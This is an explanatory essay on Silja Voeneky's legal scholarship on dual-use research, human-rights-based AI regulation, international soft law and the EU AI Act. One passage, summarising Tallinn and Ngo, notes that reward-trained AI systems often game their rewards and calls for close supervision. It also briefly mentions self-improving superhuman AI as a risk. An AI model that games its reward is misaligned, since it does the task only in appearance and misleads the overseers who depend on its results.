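# Silja Voeneky on responsible AI, risk regulation and international law

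## Who is Silja Voeneky, and how did she come to work on AI?

Silja Voeneky (in German, Vöneky; born 1969) is a German legal scholar who works on international law, human rights and the regulation of new technologies. She holds a chair at the University of Freiburg that covers international law, comparative law and legal ethics, and since July 2024 she has sat on the constitutional court of the state of Baden-Württemberg. She argues that states should govern artificial intelligence through legally binding rules grounded in human rights. She considers the codes of conduct that companies or researchers write for themselves useful, but not a substitute for law. She and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt have proposed that companies should pay a deposit before selling a high-risk AI product, meaning one that could do major damage to individual rights or common goods. The deposit would go into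 a fund that covers such damage.

Voeneky came to AI after working on war, Antarctica and bird flu. Her doctoral thesis dealt with the protection of the environment in armed conflict. According to the University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae*, she has been part of the German delegation at the Antarctic Treaty meetings since 2001, and helped negotiate an annex there on liability for environmental damage. Like the annex, the deposit scheme deals with who pays when a risky activity goes wrong.

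### Who may decide moral questions?

In 2005 the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, made her director of an independent group in Heidelberg on the "legitimation of ethical decisions". A rule is legitimate in this sense if reasons beyond its legal validity can justify it. The group worked on biotechnology and biomedicine, where governments had begun to seek advice from ethics councils. Her University of Freiburg department page describes this research as the foundation of her current work on AI regulation.

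The core of her thinking from those years is in *Die Grenzen der Argumentationskraft* (2008) ("The Limits of the Power of Argument"), an essay for the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. She asks whether there can be experts in ethics and, if so, whether they have moral authority. She answers yes to the first question. People in moral disputes look for reasons and can tell a reason from mere persuasion, which is hard to explain if moral statements only express feelings, as some philosophers have held. An ethics expert is someone who has mastered the methods of justification, such as testing a position for contradictions and gaps.

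Her answer to the second question is no, for two reasons. First, respecting people as moral agents means that each may choose a moral standpoint, so an expert's opinion carries only as much weight as the arguments behind it. Second, many moral questions have no single right answer. She borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who must either nurse his sick mother or join the armed resistance. He has good reasons for both, and by choosing he decides who he wants to be. She argues that a state deciding whether to allow the import of embryonic stem cells is in the same position, and that the choice belongs to the democratic community as a whole.

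The second ground works best when the facts are settled and only values are in dispute. A parliament needs experts when the dispute is about how dangerous something is. Under her later proposals, lawmakers would therefore set the criteria and experts would apply them to cases.

Her second book, *Recht, Moral und Ethik* (2010) ("Law, Morals and Ethics"), examines the question under German constitutional law in 699 pages. It sets out the narrow conditions under which ethics committees are justified or even required. She worries in it about what she calls the ethicalisation of law, in which ethical standards and ethics bodies take over work that statutes used to do. One example she gave the university magazine uni'wissen (2015) was the commissions that rule on individual experiments on humans. Those commissions are based on a statute, but a code that a scientific society writes for its own members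 is not, so in her terms it lacks democratic legitimacy, which requires a clear link to an act of parliament. The code could still earn what she calls output legitimacy by solving the problem.

### Bird flu and the 2014 biosecurity opinion

A problem in virology gave this theory a practical use. In 2012 two research groups, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, produced variants of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people, and only after close contact with infected poultry or contaminated surroundings, but it often kills those it infects. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations would help it spread between humans, so that health authorities could prepare. A terrorist could use the same findings to start a pandemic. An American advisory board first recommended withholding important methods and data.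 Participants in a consultation at the World Health Organization (WHO) then supported publishing everything, though with misgivings, and the board later agreed to publication in revised form. Influenza researchers suspended such experiments for a year.

This is dual-use research, meaning work done for useful ends whose results others could misuse to cause serious harm. In the life sciences, the most dangerous kind is called "dual use research of concern" (DURC).

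In the summer of 2012 the German government asked the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body created by statute, whether the country's rules were good enough. Voeneky, a member of the Council until 2016, chaired its working group on biosecurity, and the Council's newsletter, *Infobrief* (2014), names her as the group's spokesperson. She also presented the recommendations to the press. The whole Council issued the opinion, though its members disagreed on some important points.

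The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) found that German law had many rules to prevent accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, but no coherent system to prevent deliberate misuse. It recommended better training for scientists, a national code of conduct and a statute covering only dual use research of concern (DURC). The statute would define ten groups of experiments on listed microbes and toxins, including work that makes an agent more transmissible, weakens vaccines against it or recreates an eradicated one. Researchers in public and private laboratories would be legally required to check whether a project fell under the definition, record the result and, if it did, consult a new commission before starting.

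The commission would bring together life scientists, security experts and people with relevant expertise from civil society. It would consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could reach the same goal, and then vote. The vote would be advisory, but funding bodies were to refuse support to any project the commission had voted against. In *Ethikrat* (2014), an interview she gave that August, Voeneky described the commission as able to prohibit individual projects. That goes further than the opinion, under which a company paying for its own experiments could have legally ignored a negative vote. Some members wanted to close that gap by requiring a permit from a federal authority for each project. The majority preferred consultation for the time being, with a report to parliament every four years on whether permits had become necessary.

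The Council also split over experiments like those on the ferrets. Some members wanted to reverse the burden of proof for projects that would make a microbe so harmful that its spread outside the laboratory could cause a serious epidemic. They wanted the commission to vote against such a project unless it would probably bring a direct, concrete and overriding benefit for human life or health.

Why not simply ban the worst experiments? Voeneky's answer in the interview was that a ban has to describe its object exactly, and in a fast-moving science an exact description is soon out of date. A procedure can handle experiments nobody had thought of when the law was passed. The interviewer also asked whether a commission was worth the trouble for some ten projects a year. She replied that with so few cases one central body could examine each closely and decide quickly, and that without it the most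 dangerous research would go ahead with no security check at all. (The number itself was a rough guess. American authorities had found ten such projects in their own, much larger research system.)

Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences disagreed. In June 2014 they published a joint code and held that self-regulation was enough. Voeneky objected that no empirical evidence showed such codes to be effective, and that parliament must set the limits of a constitutional freedom as important as research. The first objection also applies to an untried commission, though the Council had built in a regular evaluation. The second is the argument of her 2010 book and does not depend on evidence about what works.

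### The legal terms, and what she means by risk

The Council also wanted Germany to press for an international treaty on dual-use research. The first step would be a declaration by the WHO or UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The treaty, like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, would be *hard law*, meaning legally binding rules (statutes, EU regulations, treaties and customary international law). The declaration would be *soft law*, by which Voeneky means rules that states or international organisations agree on to guide conduct without legally binding anyone. Her definition therefore excludes a company's own code.

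Voeneky uses *regulation* to mean rules made by states and international organisations, such as a statutory duty to consult a commission. She uses *governance* more broadly to include private rules as well, such as the Max Planck Society's code for its researchers.

She also defines *risk* broadly, as an unwanted event that may or may not occur, even if nobody can estimate its probability. She therefore counts both car accidents, which insurers can estimate for the next year, and a terrorist's use of a virus from a laboratory, whose probability nobody can estimate. She does not conclude that every risk must be eliminated. Societies accept a predictable number of road deaths because drivers gain mobility and agree to the danger, and because traffic law keeps the number down. But she thinks it is rational to aim for zero risk from a virus that could cause a pandemic, because the probability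 is above zero and the damage might be catastrophic.

On its own, that test would cover far too much, since almost any ambitious research has some tiny chance of disaster. Forgoing research can also do harm, as the German Ethics Council pointed out, because that research might have stopped a natural epidemic. In practice, her position therefore depends mostly on a second requirement, that measures against a risk must be proportionate to it.

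### From viruses to AI

According to an older University of Freiburg profile, *Prof. Dr. Silja Voeneky*, she began working on risk governance under international law in 2015–16, when she was a fellow of the Human Rights Program at Harvard Law School. Her interest probably began earlier, since the university's *Research* page lists a project on the law and governance of existential risks, those that could make humanity extinct, dated 2008 to 2022. In April 2016 she spoke at Harvard and at Cambridge on existential risks and human rights. The first talk listed on the university's *Responsible AI* page with artificial intelligence in its title is one she gave in March 2017, at a meeting in the British Embassy in Berlin.

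That move makes sense for someone with her background, because AI research is also useful work that might end in great harm, with little past experience from which to calculate the odds. The Ethics Council's plan relied on research funding for enforcement, but a company that finances its own AI products doesn't depend on grants. A rule for such companies needs another means of enforcement, such as the deposit.

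In autumn 2018 Voeneky started a group on responsible AI at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS) with the roboticist Wolfram Burgard, the neurologist Philipp Kellmeyer and the philosopher Oliver Müller. The group ran until 2021. According to the project description in FRIAS's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, they set out to examine whether existing statutes, treaties, soft law and codes of conduct could govern interactions between humans and intelligent systems, and who should be liable for harm. They also planned to study technical safeguards for people who use intelligent software and robots, and how such machines affect philosophical ideas of agency. In June 2020 the group held an online conference, "Global Perspectives on Responsible AI", with speakers from Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States.

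A later project, AI-Trust (2020–2024), dealt with trustworthy AI in medicine. Another, ReScaLe, which the university lists as current, deals with responsible and scalable learning for robots that assist humans. *New visitor at CECS* (2024), a University of Copenhagen profile, also mentions her part in an Emerging Tech and Adaptive Governance research initiative. She and Schmidt use "adaptive" for rules that change as evidence comes in.

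### The Cambridge Handbook

The main product of the FRIAS years is *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the group's four members edited, with Voeneky named first. It is free to read online. Its 28 chapters, in eight parts, cover technical and philosophical foundations, governance, liability, discrimination, data, company boards, medicine and war.

In the *Introduction*, Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues offer the book as a basis for working out what the features of "responsible AI" could be, without defining the term precisely. They commit only to the general aim that governance should help scientific progress and the stability and flourishing of individuals and humanity. So the term describes how people ought to develop and control AI more than any property of a machine, and the contributors interpret it differently.

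Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo take an engineering approach to responsible AI. They want AI systems that have no goals of their own and carry out whatever task a person delegates to them. But a system trained to earn a reward often learns to game the reward instead of doing the task, so they call for continuous, high-quality supervision, for instance by evaluating the reasons a system gives for its choices. To keep up with more capable systems, people could train AI to produce the reward signals for its successors.

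The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf a machine takes risks, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. Suppose a rescue robot can either save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. A human rescuer might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But the robot's designer is choosing for a thousand such emergencies at once, where the cautious rule saves a thousand people and the bold one saves about fifteen hundred. Whether to program the caution that people commonly show depends on whether the robot stands in for the rescuer or for the designer.

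Thomas Metzinger, also a philosopher, writes about a global charter for AI. He wants worldwide safety standards and early action to prevent an arms race. He also wants researchers to avoid creating artificial consciousness, because if a machine can suffer, people can multiply that suffering by copying the machine.

The contributors do not all share the editors' sense of urgency. Matthias Paul argues that AI in finance usually creates no new risks and can reduce old ones, and he regards the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as a suitable approach. Schmidt and Voeneky argue in the same volume that the draft needs supplementing. The international lawyer Thomas Burri traces the draft's origins and finds that general ethical norms on AI entered it without engaging international law.

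## Why does she base AI rules on human rights, and what should international law do?

Voeneky developed her argument for the worst disasters that technology could cause, and later applied it to AI as a whole. *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Voeneky, 2018) covers existential risks and global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill very many people or destroy a major part of the earth. She considered only risks from scientific and technical progress, because humans create those and are fully responsible if the harm occurs. Her examples included experiments that make microbes more dangerous, large-scale interventions in the climate, and AI.

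Scholars had debated such risks for years while leaving human rights law aside. Some scientists had even argued that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". If human rights could support a system for governing these risks, Voeneky wrote, that would undermine the claim. Voeneky and Neuman, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, the book in which the chapter appeared, give her conclusion: human rights law obliges states to assess such risks and to reduce them in proportion to their probability and severity. (Gerald Neuman, her co-editor, is a human rights lawyer at Harvard.)

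### From legitimacy to a duty to protect

In 2020 she made the same case for AI. She starts from legitimacy, asking what reasons could justify rules on AI. She also wants the rules to fit existing international law, as far as that law expresses justified moral values.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even if they would produce the best outcome. Human rights are deontological in this sense. Utilitarians instead choose the act that will probably bring the most benefit overall. Voeneky thinks that both views have reasonable grounds and that nobody can show one to be better in general. She draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that even our standards of rationality rest on values, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge. She therefore asks the narrower question of which kind of ethics best suits the regulation of AI.

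Voeneky bases AI rules on human rights for largely practical reasons. AI crosses borders, and human rights already bind states around the world. Unlike a company's code of ethics, they can also be enforced by courts, such as the European Court of Human Rights. The main treaty in her argument is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty with more than 170 parties, including the United States. Some human rights also belong to customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

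The point about courts holds better for Europe than for the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that the treaty's main provisions would not be directly enforceable in American courts. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so her argument there has to rest on customary law. She and Schmidt relied on customary law in 2022, when they called the protection of customary human rights a core obligation of every state.

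Voeneky also uses human rights to identify the interests at stake. One is the freedom of research, which she derives from the Covenant's freedoms of thought and expression. Protecting other people's life, health, privacy and equal treatment can justify proportionate limits on that freedom. How far a state may limit research depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of mass death might justify strict conditions on an experiment that a small chance of bad film recommendations would not. Schwamborn (2024), in *The Responsibility to and for Progress in International Law*, cites her approach as similar to his own and reaches much the same conclusion, that freedom of science allows regulation only after a comprehensive risk assessment and a proportionality test.

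The Covenant provides that the right to life "shall be protected by law". Voeneky takes this to mean that a state must not only refrain from killing people but also protect them from one another, and from companies. States have wide discretion in how they do this, but their measures must not be ineffective. The duty also covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. She cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who showed that a duty not to harm people can extend to a duty not to raise their risk of harm. Human rights also entitle people to take part in decisions that affect them, though she says lawyers still have to work out the details.

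### Why not just add up the benefits and harms?

Voeneky rejects utilitarianism only as the primary standard for AI rules. She argues that in many cases nobody can calculate the risks and benefits. For example, nobody can quantify the risk that criminals will misuse an AI system or predict the benefits of basic research, although later benefits often depend on that research.

But a proportionality test also needs estimates of probability and harm. If nobody can make them, a judge who weighs the freedom of research against the right to life is not obviously better off than a utilitarian. Voeneky accepts part of this objection. She wants a risk-benefit assessment of each AI system, as far as one is possible and rational, and treats it as part of applying human rights.

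The remaining disagreement is about how to use the estimates. A utilitarian needs them to find the best option overall. A court needs them to decide whether a state took effective action without going further than necessary, and it can often decide that with poor data. Human rights also prevent a regulator from accepting discrimination against a small group because a system is convenient for everyone else. That seems a better reason than the missing numbers to prefer human rights.

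### Whom does the duty protect?

Human rights belong to individuals, but extinction threatens humanity as a whole, including people not yet born. Voeneky concedes that even the right to life does not aim to protect humanity. She replies that humanity consists of individuals, and that states must protect a child born today throughout its life, which in many countries can be expected to last more than 70 years. She therefore interprets states' human rights duties as extending about 70 years into the future.

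This reply covers most forecasts about dangerous AI. A disaster that killed everyone within the next 70 years would kill many people who are alive and have rights now, so the duty to prevent it doesn't depend on any rights of future generations. The reply doesn't cover a harm that begins in 150 years. It also gives no extra weight to the loss of all the generations that would have followed, which many philosophers think makes extinction so much worse than other disasters. Voeneky and Neuman report that the Harvard lawyer I. Glenn Cohen, writing in the same book, finds it implausible to exclude children who are certain to exist from the human right to health. If the same is true of the right to life, Voeneky could drop the 70-year limit, but she would then need a more contested reading of the treaties.

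The United States poses a different problem, because it disputes the duty to protect people against private harm. It raised this objection in 2017, in comments on a draft by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. Voeneky records the objection, and she can cite against it the Covenant's wording and several decisions in which the European Court of Human Rights found a positive duty to protect life. The Committee kept the duty in its final text of 2018. But the Committee's interpretations do not legally bind states, and the European Court has no jurisdiction over the United States. Her legal argument is therefore weakest in the country where many leading AI companies are based.

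Harm across borders is another problem, because the Covenant obliges each state to secure the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. If an AI system built in one country injures people in another, they may have no claim under the Covenant against the state that failed to regulate its developer. Schwamborn offers a partial remedy, since he also relies on duties that states owe each other. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal dealt with damage in the United States from a smelter in Canada. Schwamborn argues that states may promote technology but may not use that freedom to harm the rights of equally sovereign states. He admits that states dispute how far such general principles bind them.

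Voeneky and Neuman worry about overburdening human rights. They ask how a system drafted for other purposes can deal with existential risks, and warn that rights can become blurred if lawyers stretch them too far. In 2020, Voeneky responded by relying on rights already in the treaties. She left open whether AI calls for new rights, such as a right to digital autonomy, and whether a new right that corporations could claim would undermine the rights of natural persons.

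### Human experts and superhuman AI

Voeneky agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that people should regard AI systems as tools. Even a system as autonomous as a person would lack a person's vulnerability and mortality. She proposes that an AI system that serves people must be at least as good as a human being, or as a human expert where only experts may do the job. A program that diagnoses illness, for example, would have to match a doctor. She considers this stricter than the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of "beneficial machines", whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. A machine might serve its owner's aims fairly well and still do the job worse than a professional.

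Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, held that people have an ethical obligation to use an AI system that does a task better than a human. For Voeneky, an AI system must at least match a human expert, but meeting that requirement does not settle whether anyone should use it. She also wants humans to make the decision where human rights or human dignity are seriously at risk, so that a judge, not a machine, decides a defendant's fate. This second requirement matters more as AI improves, because more systems will meet the first.

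She thinks regulators should look at AI's possible effects on human rights rather than sort it mainly by whether it is narrow (good at particular tasks) or general. This lets her treat superhuman AI, which would exceed human intelligence in general, within the same framework as a biased hiring program. In 2022 she and Schmidt described how an AI system might build a better one, which could improve itself even more easily, until nobody could make reliable predictions. They noted that some people called this science fiction, while some experts expected superhuman AI by 2050. They classed it as a low-probability, high-impact risk that states should not ignore.

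Her 2022 description of the risk as "low probability" is out of date. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was doing a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research. Her framework still applies, because it holds that the duty to reduce a risk grows with its probability. States therefore owe more protection now than her wording suggested.

### The OECD principles and the example of biotechnology

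In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI. Voeneky calls it the first universal soft law on AI in general. Its five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. By 2020, 43 states had adopted them, including the United States, Japan and Germany. She grants that soft law has advantages, since states can draft it quickly with experts' help, it can record what they already agree on, and it may gain influence without binding anyone.

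She still thinks the Recommendation sets too low a standard. Companies should adopt safeguards that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", which leaves them a lot of discretion. She considers unjustified bias one of AI's key problems and thinks a general call for risk management is not enough to address it. Companies "should be accountable", but the text doesn't mention legal liability. The advice to governments covers research funding, digital infrastructure, a favourable policy environment, skills and international cooperation. It neither stresses that governments must protect human rights nor mentions superhuman AI.

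Voeneky fears that this emphasis on private companies could undermine the duties that states already have. A non-binding text cannot repeal a treaty, so any such effect would be political. A government could point to its support for the principles instead of passing a law, though she gives no example of this. The principles remain non-binding after the OECD's 2024 revision, which added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that threaten undue harm.

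She also objects to how the OECD chose its advisers. The expert group had about 50 members, from governments, universities, civil society and companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook. Voeneky argues that advice from people whom AI companies employ or pay is not entirely independent. She proposes three separate groups: experts without financial links to companies, experts who work for companies, and members of civil society. Each would write its own recommendations, and states would compare them and choose or combine the most convincing. It may be hard to fill the first group, since so many AI experts work for companies or depend on their money. But separate recommendations would let everyone see where the company experts disagree with the others, which is hidden in a single joint text.

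Voeneky contrasts AI with biotechnology, where states did agree on treaties. The best example is the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 on genetically modified organisms, which has more than 170 parties. It follows the precautionary principle, under which states may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. A further protocol on liability has been in force since 2018. She concludes that states can regulate a technology even when it develops quickly, and that whether they do depends on whether they want to.

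The comparison has limits. The Cartagena Protocol mainly governs the movement of modified organisms between countries, but AI models can cross borders as downloads, which are harder to stop than a shipment of seeds. The United States never joined the protocol, as Voeneky and Schmidt acknowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of her examples, does not restrict research for peaceful purposes, so it does not solve the problem of dual-use research, which she had worked on at the Ethics Council.

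### A declaration on "AI Ethics and Human Rights"

She proposes that the United Nations or UNESCO adopt a declaration on "AI Ethics and Human Rights", modelled on UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and human rights. States would first identify the areas of AI research and use that severely endanger core human rights, then agree on specific rules for those areas, for instance to protect data about people's brains. The declaration would also include familiar principles of AI ethics, such as fairness and explainability, as long as they are compatible with human rights and make those rights more specific.

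Although she criticises soft law, she proposes this declaration, which is also soft law, because it would spell out what binding human rights already require. The legal force would come from the treaties behind it, so a state that ignored the declaration could still be breaking the law. How well this works depends on whether states and courts accept the declaration as a correct reading of the treaties, and nothing would oblige them to.

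Burri (2022), another contributor to her Handbook, doubts that international law has much of a role. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a process he calls norm diffusion. Researchers, engineers' associations, campaigners and companies wrote ethical principles for AI, especially from 2015 onwards. In 2018 the European Commission appointed experts, who turned such ideas into guidelines. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act then made many of them into legal duties. For example, the common principle that AI should not be biased became a duty to examine training data for possible bias. States had not first agreed on any of this in a treaty.

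Burri concludes that international law played no active part in making AI rules. A treaty would come after national legislatures had settled their own rules, and could only repeat a consensus that others had reached. He still thinks international texts can make norms more durable, spread them to poorer countries and reduce their Western bias.

Burri describes how the rules came about, and Voeneky argues about what would justify them, so both can be right. His account also gives her a reason to worry. He finds that the draft inherited the softness of the ethical principles, because it lets companies judge for themselves which risks are acceptable. This is close to what she had earlier called the ethicalisation of law. But ethics did not clearly displace law here, since the principles became part of a binding statute.

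### What states have agreed on since

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 that comes close to what Voeneky had proposed the year before. It lists human rights and human dignity first among its values, then sets out the usual ethical principles, and has a long section for governments on subjects such as health, education and the environment. It also rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In November 2025 UNESCO added a recommendation on neurotechnology, which covers the brain data that she had singled out. Both texts are soft law, and most of their provisions are broader than the specific rules she had in mind.

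The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, went further than she had asked. In May 2024 it adopted what CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, several Latin American countries and the European Union took part in the negotiations. China did not. The treaty requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout each system's life.

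So a treaty was possible, though its timing supports Burri. The Council of Europe adopted it four days before EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act.

The treaty's treatment of companies and its exemptions would both matter to Voeneky. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had called since 2020 for a treaty that also covered private actors. Under the final text, a state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies that act for them, but for all other companies it may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking other suitable measures. That choice is a serious weakness for someone whose argument depends on protecting people from private harm. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the way the treaty handles public and private uses to its origin in the Council of Europe. The treaty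 also does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Most research and development is exempt until someone tests or uses a system in a way that could affect human rights. An AI system that is dangerous while still in the laboratory could therefore escape the treaty, which matters for Voeneky because her 2018 argument was about research.

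The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed that day. Signatories must also ratify it to be bound by its obligations, and the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

The drafting process only partly met Voeneky's demand for independence. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists internet companies, civil society groups and academics among the observers, who could attend the committee's meetings but not vote. This left the decisions to governments, but the process did not produce separate drafts that would have shown what each group wanted.

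The United Nations has chosen to build shared knowledge about AI before making rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel summarises research for governments without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The disclosure rule addresses part of Voeneky's complaint about the OECD's experts, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can adopt binding rules. Voeneky also wanted states to spell out what their human rights duties require, whereas the panel assesses evidence about AI.

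## What does she find wrong with the EU AI Act and other existing rules?

In 2020 Voeneky argued that whether law keeps up with AI depends on political will, and she rejected the claim, often made by opponents of new rules, that it cannot keep up. As evidence she cited the biotechnology treaties and the technical rules for cars that states have agreed on under a 1958 UN treaty. In 2017 and 2018 states amended the rules on steering and braking to give partly self-driving cars a legal basis. The new steering rules distinguish, for instance, a system that helps park a car at no more than 10 km/h from one that suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it.

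Voeneky expected governments to lack the will to make rules that they think would harm their economic growth or security. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Austria wanted a ban, Germany and France wanted a non-binding code, and the United States and Russia stressed the weapons' advantages. Russia also suggested that an "upper-level control system" could intervene instead of a human operator. Voeneky pointed out that this might be another AI system.

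The car example doesn't fully support her argument. Carmakers stood to gain from those amendments, which let them sell new features, and rules that an industry wants are easier to update than rules that restrict it. Her own research network, the University of Freiburg's *Adaptive Governance of Emerging Technologies (AdGovEm)*, is more pessimistic, describing innovation as outpacing political and legal change "in many dimensions". Her view and the network's are compatible if governments could keep up but often don't.

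### Why approval and lawsuits can both fail

Some states rely mainly on checks before a product goes on sale. The strictest is a permit procedure, under which a company may sell a product only after an authority approves it. Other states, including the United States in many sectors, rely more on liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation. In 2022 Schmidt and Voeneky argued that both approaches have major weaknesses, even when combined.

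A company can get around a permit procedure, especially when it understands a new technology better than the authority does. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien*, the German version of their chapter, Schmidt and Vöneky (2021) cite an analysis that blamed excessive trust in numerical performance requirements, a poor design process and the lack of independent expert checks. In the diesel scandal, Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

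Liability applies after the damage is done, and it is unclear how far the threat of a lawsuit deters a company from selling a dangerous product. The company weighs a small and uncertain risk of paying later against large profits now. If it loses in court, it may still limit what it pays through a settlement or bankruptcy. Their main example is Purdue Pharma, which sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin in the United States and filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of claims. A 2021 settlement plan would have raised about $10 billion but also protected the family that owned the company from future civil suits. The US Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024, and in 2025 a judge approved a new one that does not impose this protection on victims who refuse it.

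Schmidt and Voeneky picked these cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often either system fails. Flying is very safe under the same kind of certification that the 737 MAX passed. American regulators had also approved OxyContin, so the opioid crisis counts against permits as well as lawsuits. Liability can be expensive. BP paid tens of billions of dollars for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, another of their examples, though the threat of those costs did not prevent the spill. This evidence is enough to support their proposal to keep both systems and add the deposit.

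### Brain devices and self-driving cars

A brain–computer interface records or stimulates brain activity. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers brain stimulators even if the maker sells them for a non-medical purpose, such as better concentration. A high-risk device needs a certificate from an outside certifying body, and for some devices a panel of experts also gives an opinion, but this is a lighter check than the one for a new medicine, which needs a permit from a public authority that reviews clinical trial results. Voeneky sees no good reason for the difference if the danger to health is the same. She finds it even harder to justify for a consumer gadget with no medical benefit to weigh against the danger.

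The gap between the rules for medicines and those for devices is narrower than she and Schmidt suggest. They mention clinical trials only for medicines, but makers of implants and other devices in the highest risk class must normally test them on people too. In 2022 the Commission moved non-medical brain stimulators into that class. The main remaining difference is that a public authority approves a medicine, while a certifier chosen and paid by the manufacturer approves a device.

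A bigger gap is that the medical device rules do not cover headsets that only record brain activity for a game or a fitness app. In 2020 Voeneky also asked whether the EU's data protection law covers brain data from such products, since that data may not fit its definitions of health data and biometric data. The AI Act has closed part of this gap. IAPP's *Neurotechnologies under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans systems that recognise emotions at work and in education, including those that use brain data, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare*, finds other gaps and inconsistencies in how the medical device rules and the AI Act protect patients, for instance when therapists use social robots that may affect a patient's autonomy and trust.

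Her second example is a 2017 German road traffic law. It lets drivers use a highly or fully automated driving function if they use it for its "intended purpose". Neither the statute nor a government regulation defines that purpose, so the carmaker does. Schmidt and Voeneky regard this as self-regulation by a private company in a high-risk field. They argue that the clause may be too vague for the German constitution, which requires legal rules to be clear to the people they govern. They also find it striking that parliament passed the law before the federal ethics commission on automated driving published its report.

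The carmaker's freedom has limits that they do not discuss. Under the same statute, the driver must be able to override the system at any time, and the system must meet international or EU technical rules. A carmaker can therefore limit its system to motorways, but it cannot set its own safety standard. In 2021 Germany also passed a law for driverless cars in approved areas. These cars need an operating permit from the federal motor transport authority, the kind of prior approval that Voeneky finds missing elsewhere.

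### No permit for high-risk AI

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, and the EU adopted the law in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques, and regulates high-risk systems, including those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. Providers of high-risk systems have many duties, including managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping records and making human oversight possible.

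Schmidt and Voeneky objected above all that the draft contained no permit procedure. It required only a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, and for most listed uses the provider does this check itself. An outside certifying body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one, such as many medical devices. The adopted Act keeps this arrangement but also lets a provider avoid most of the duties for a listed use if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors, a worry Voeneky also had about the carmakers.

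The Commission defended its decision not to require permits by arguing that AI was very innovative, regulation was at an early stage and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. It concluded that self-assessment combined with strong enforcement afterwards was a reasonable solution. Schmidt and Voeneky doubted this, and compared the draft with the much stricter rules for drugs and vaccines.

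Later events support both sides of the argument over permits. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need were not ready. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of changes to its digital laws called the Digital Omnibus (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*). The amendments of 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If experts could not finish the standards in time, a permit authority would have struggled to judge applications. But the Commission had promised strong enforcement in place of permits, and in December 2026 there are still no high-risk duties to enforce, so a company can sell most high-risk systems in the EU without even the self-assessment that Voeneky found too weak.

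She and Schmidt also doubted that the penalties would work, because the draft set only maximum fines, from €10 million to €30 million, and let member states decide the amount in each case. They did not mention that the draft also allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The adopted Act allows up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other violations, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, 3% would be €9 billion. The maximum fines for EU institutions are much lower, at €1.5 million and €750,000, though both are higher than in the draft.

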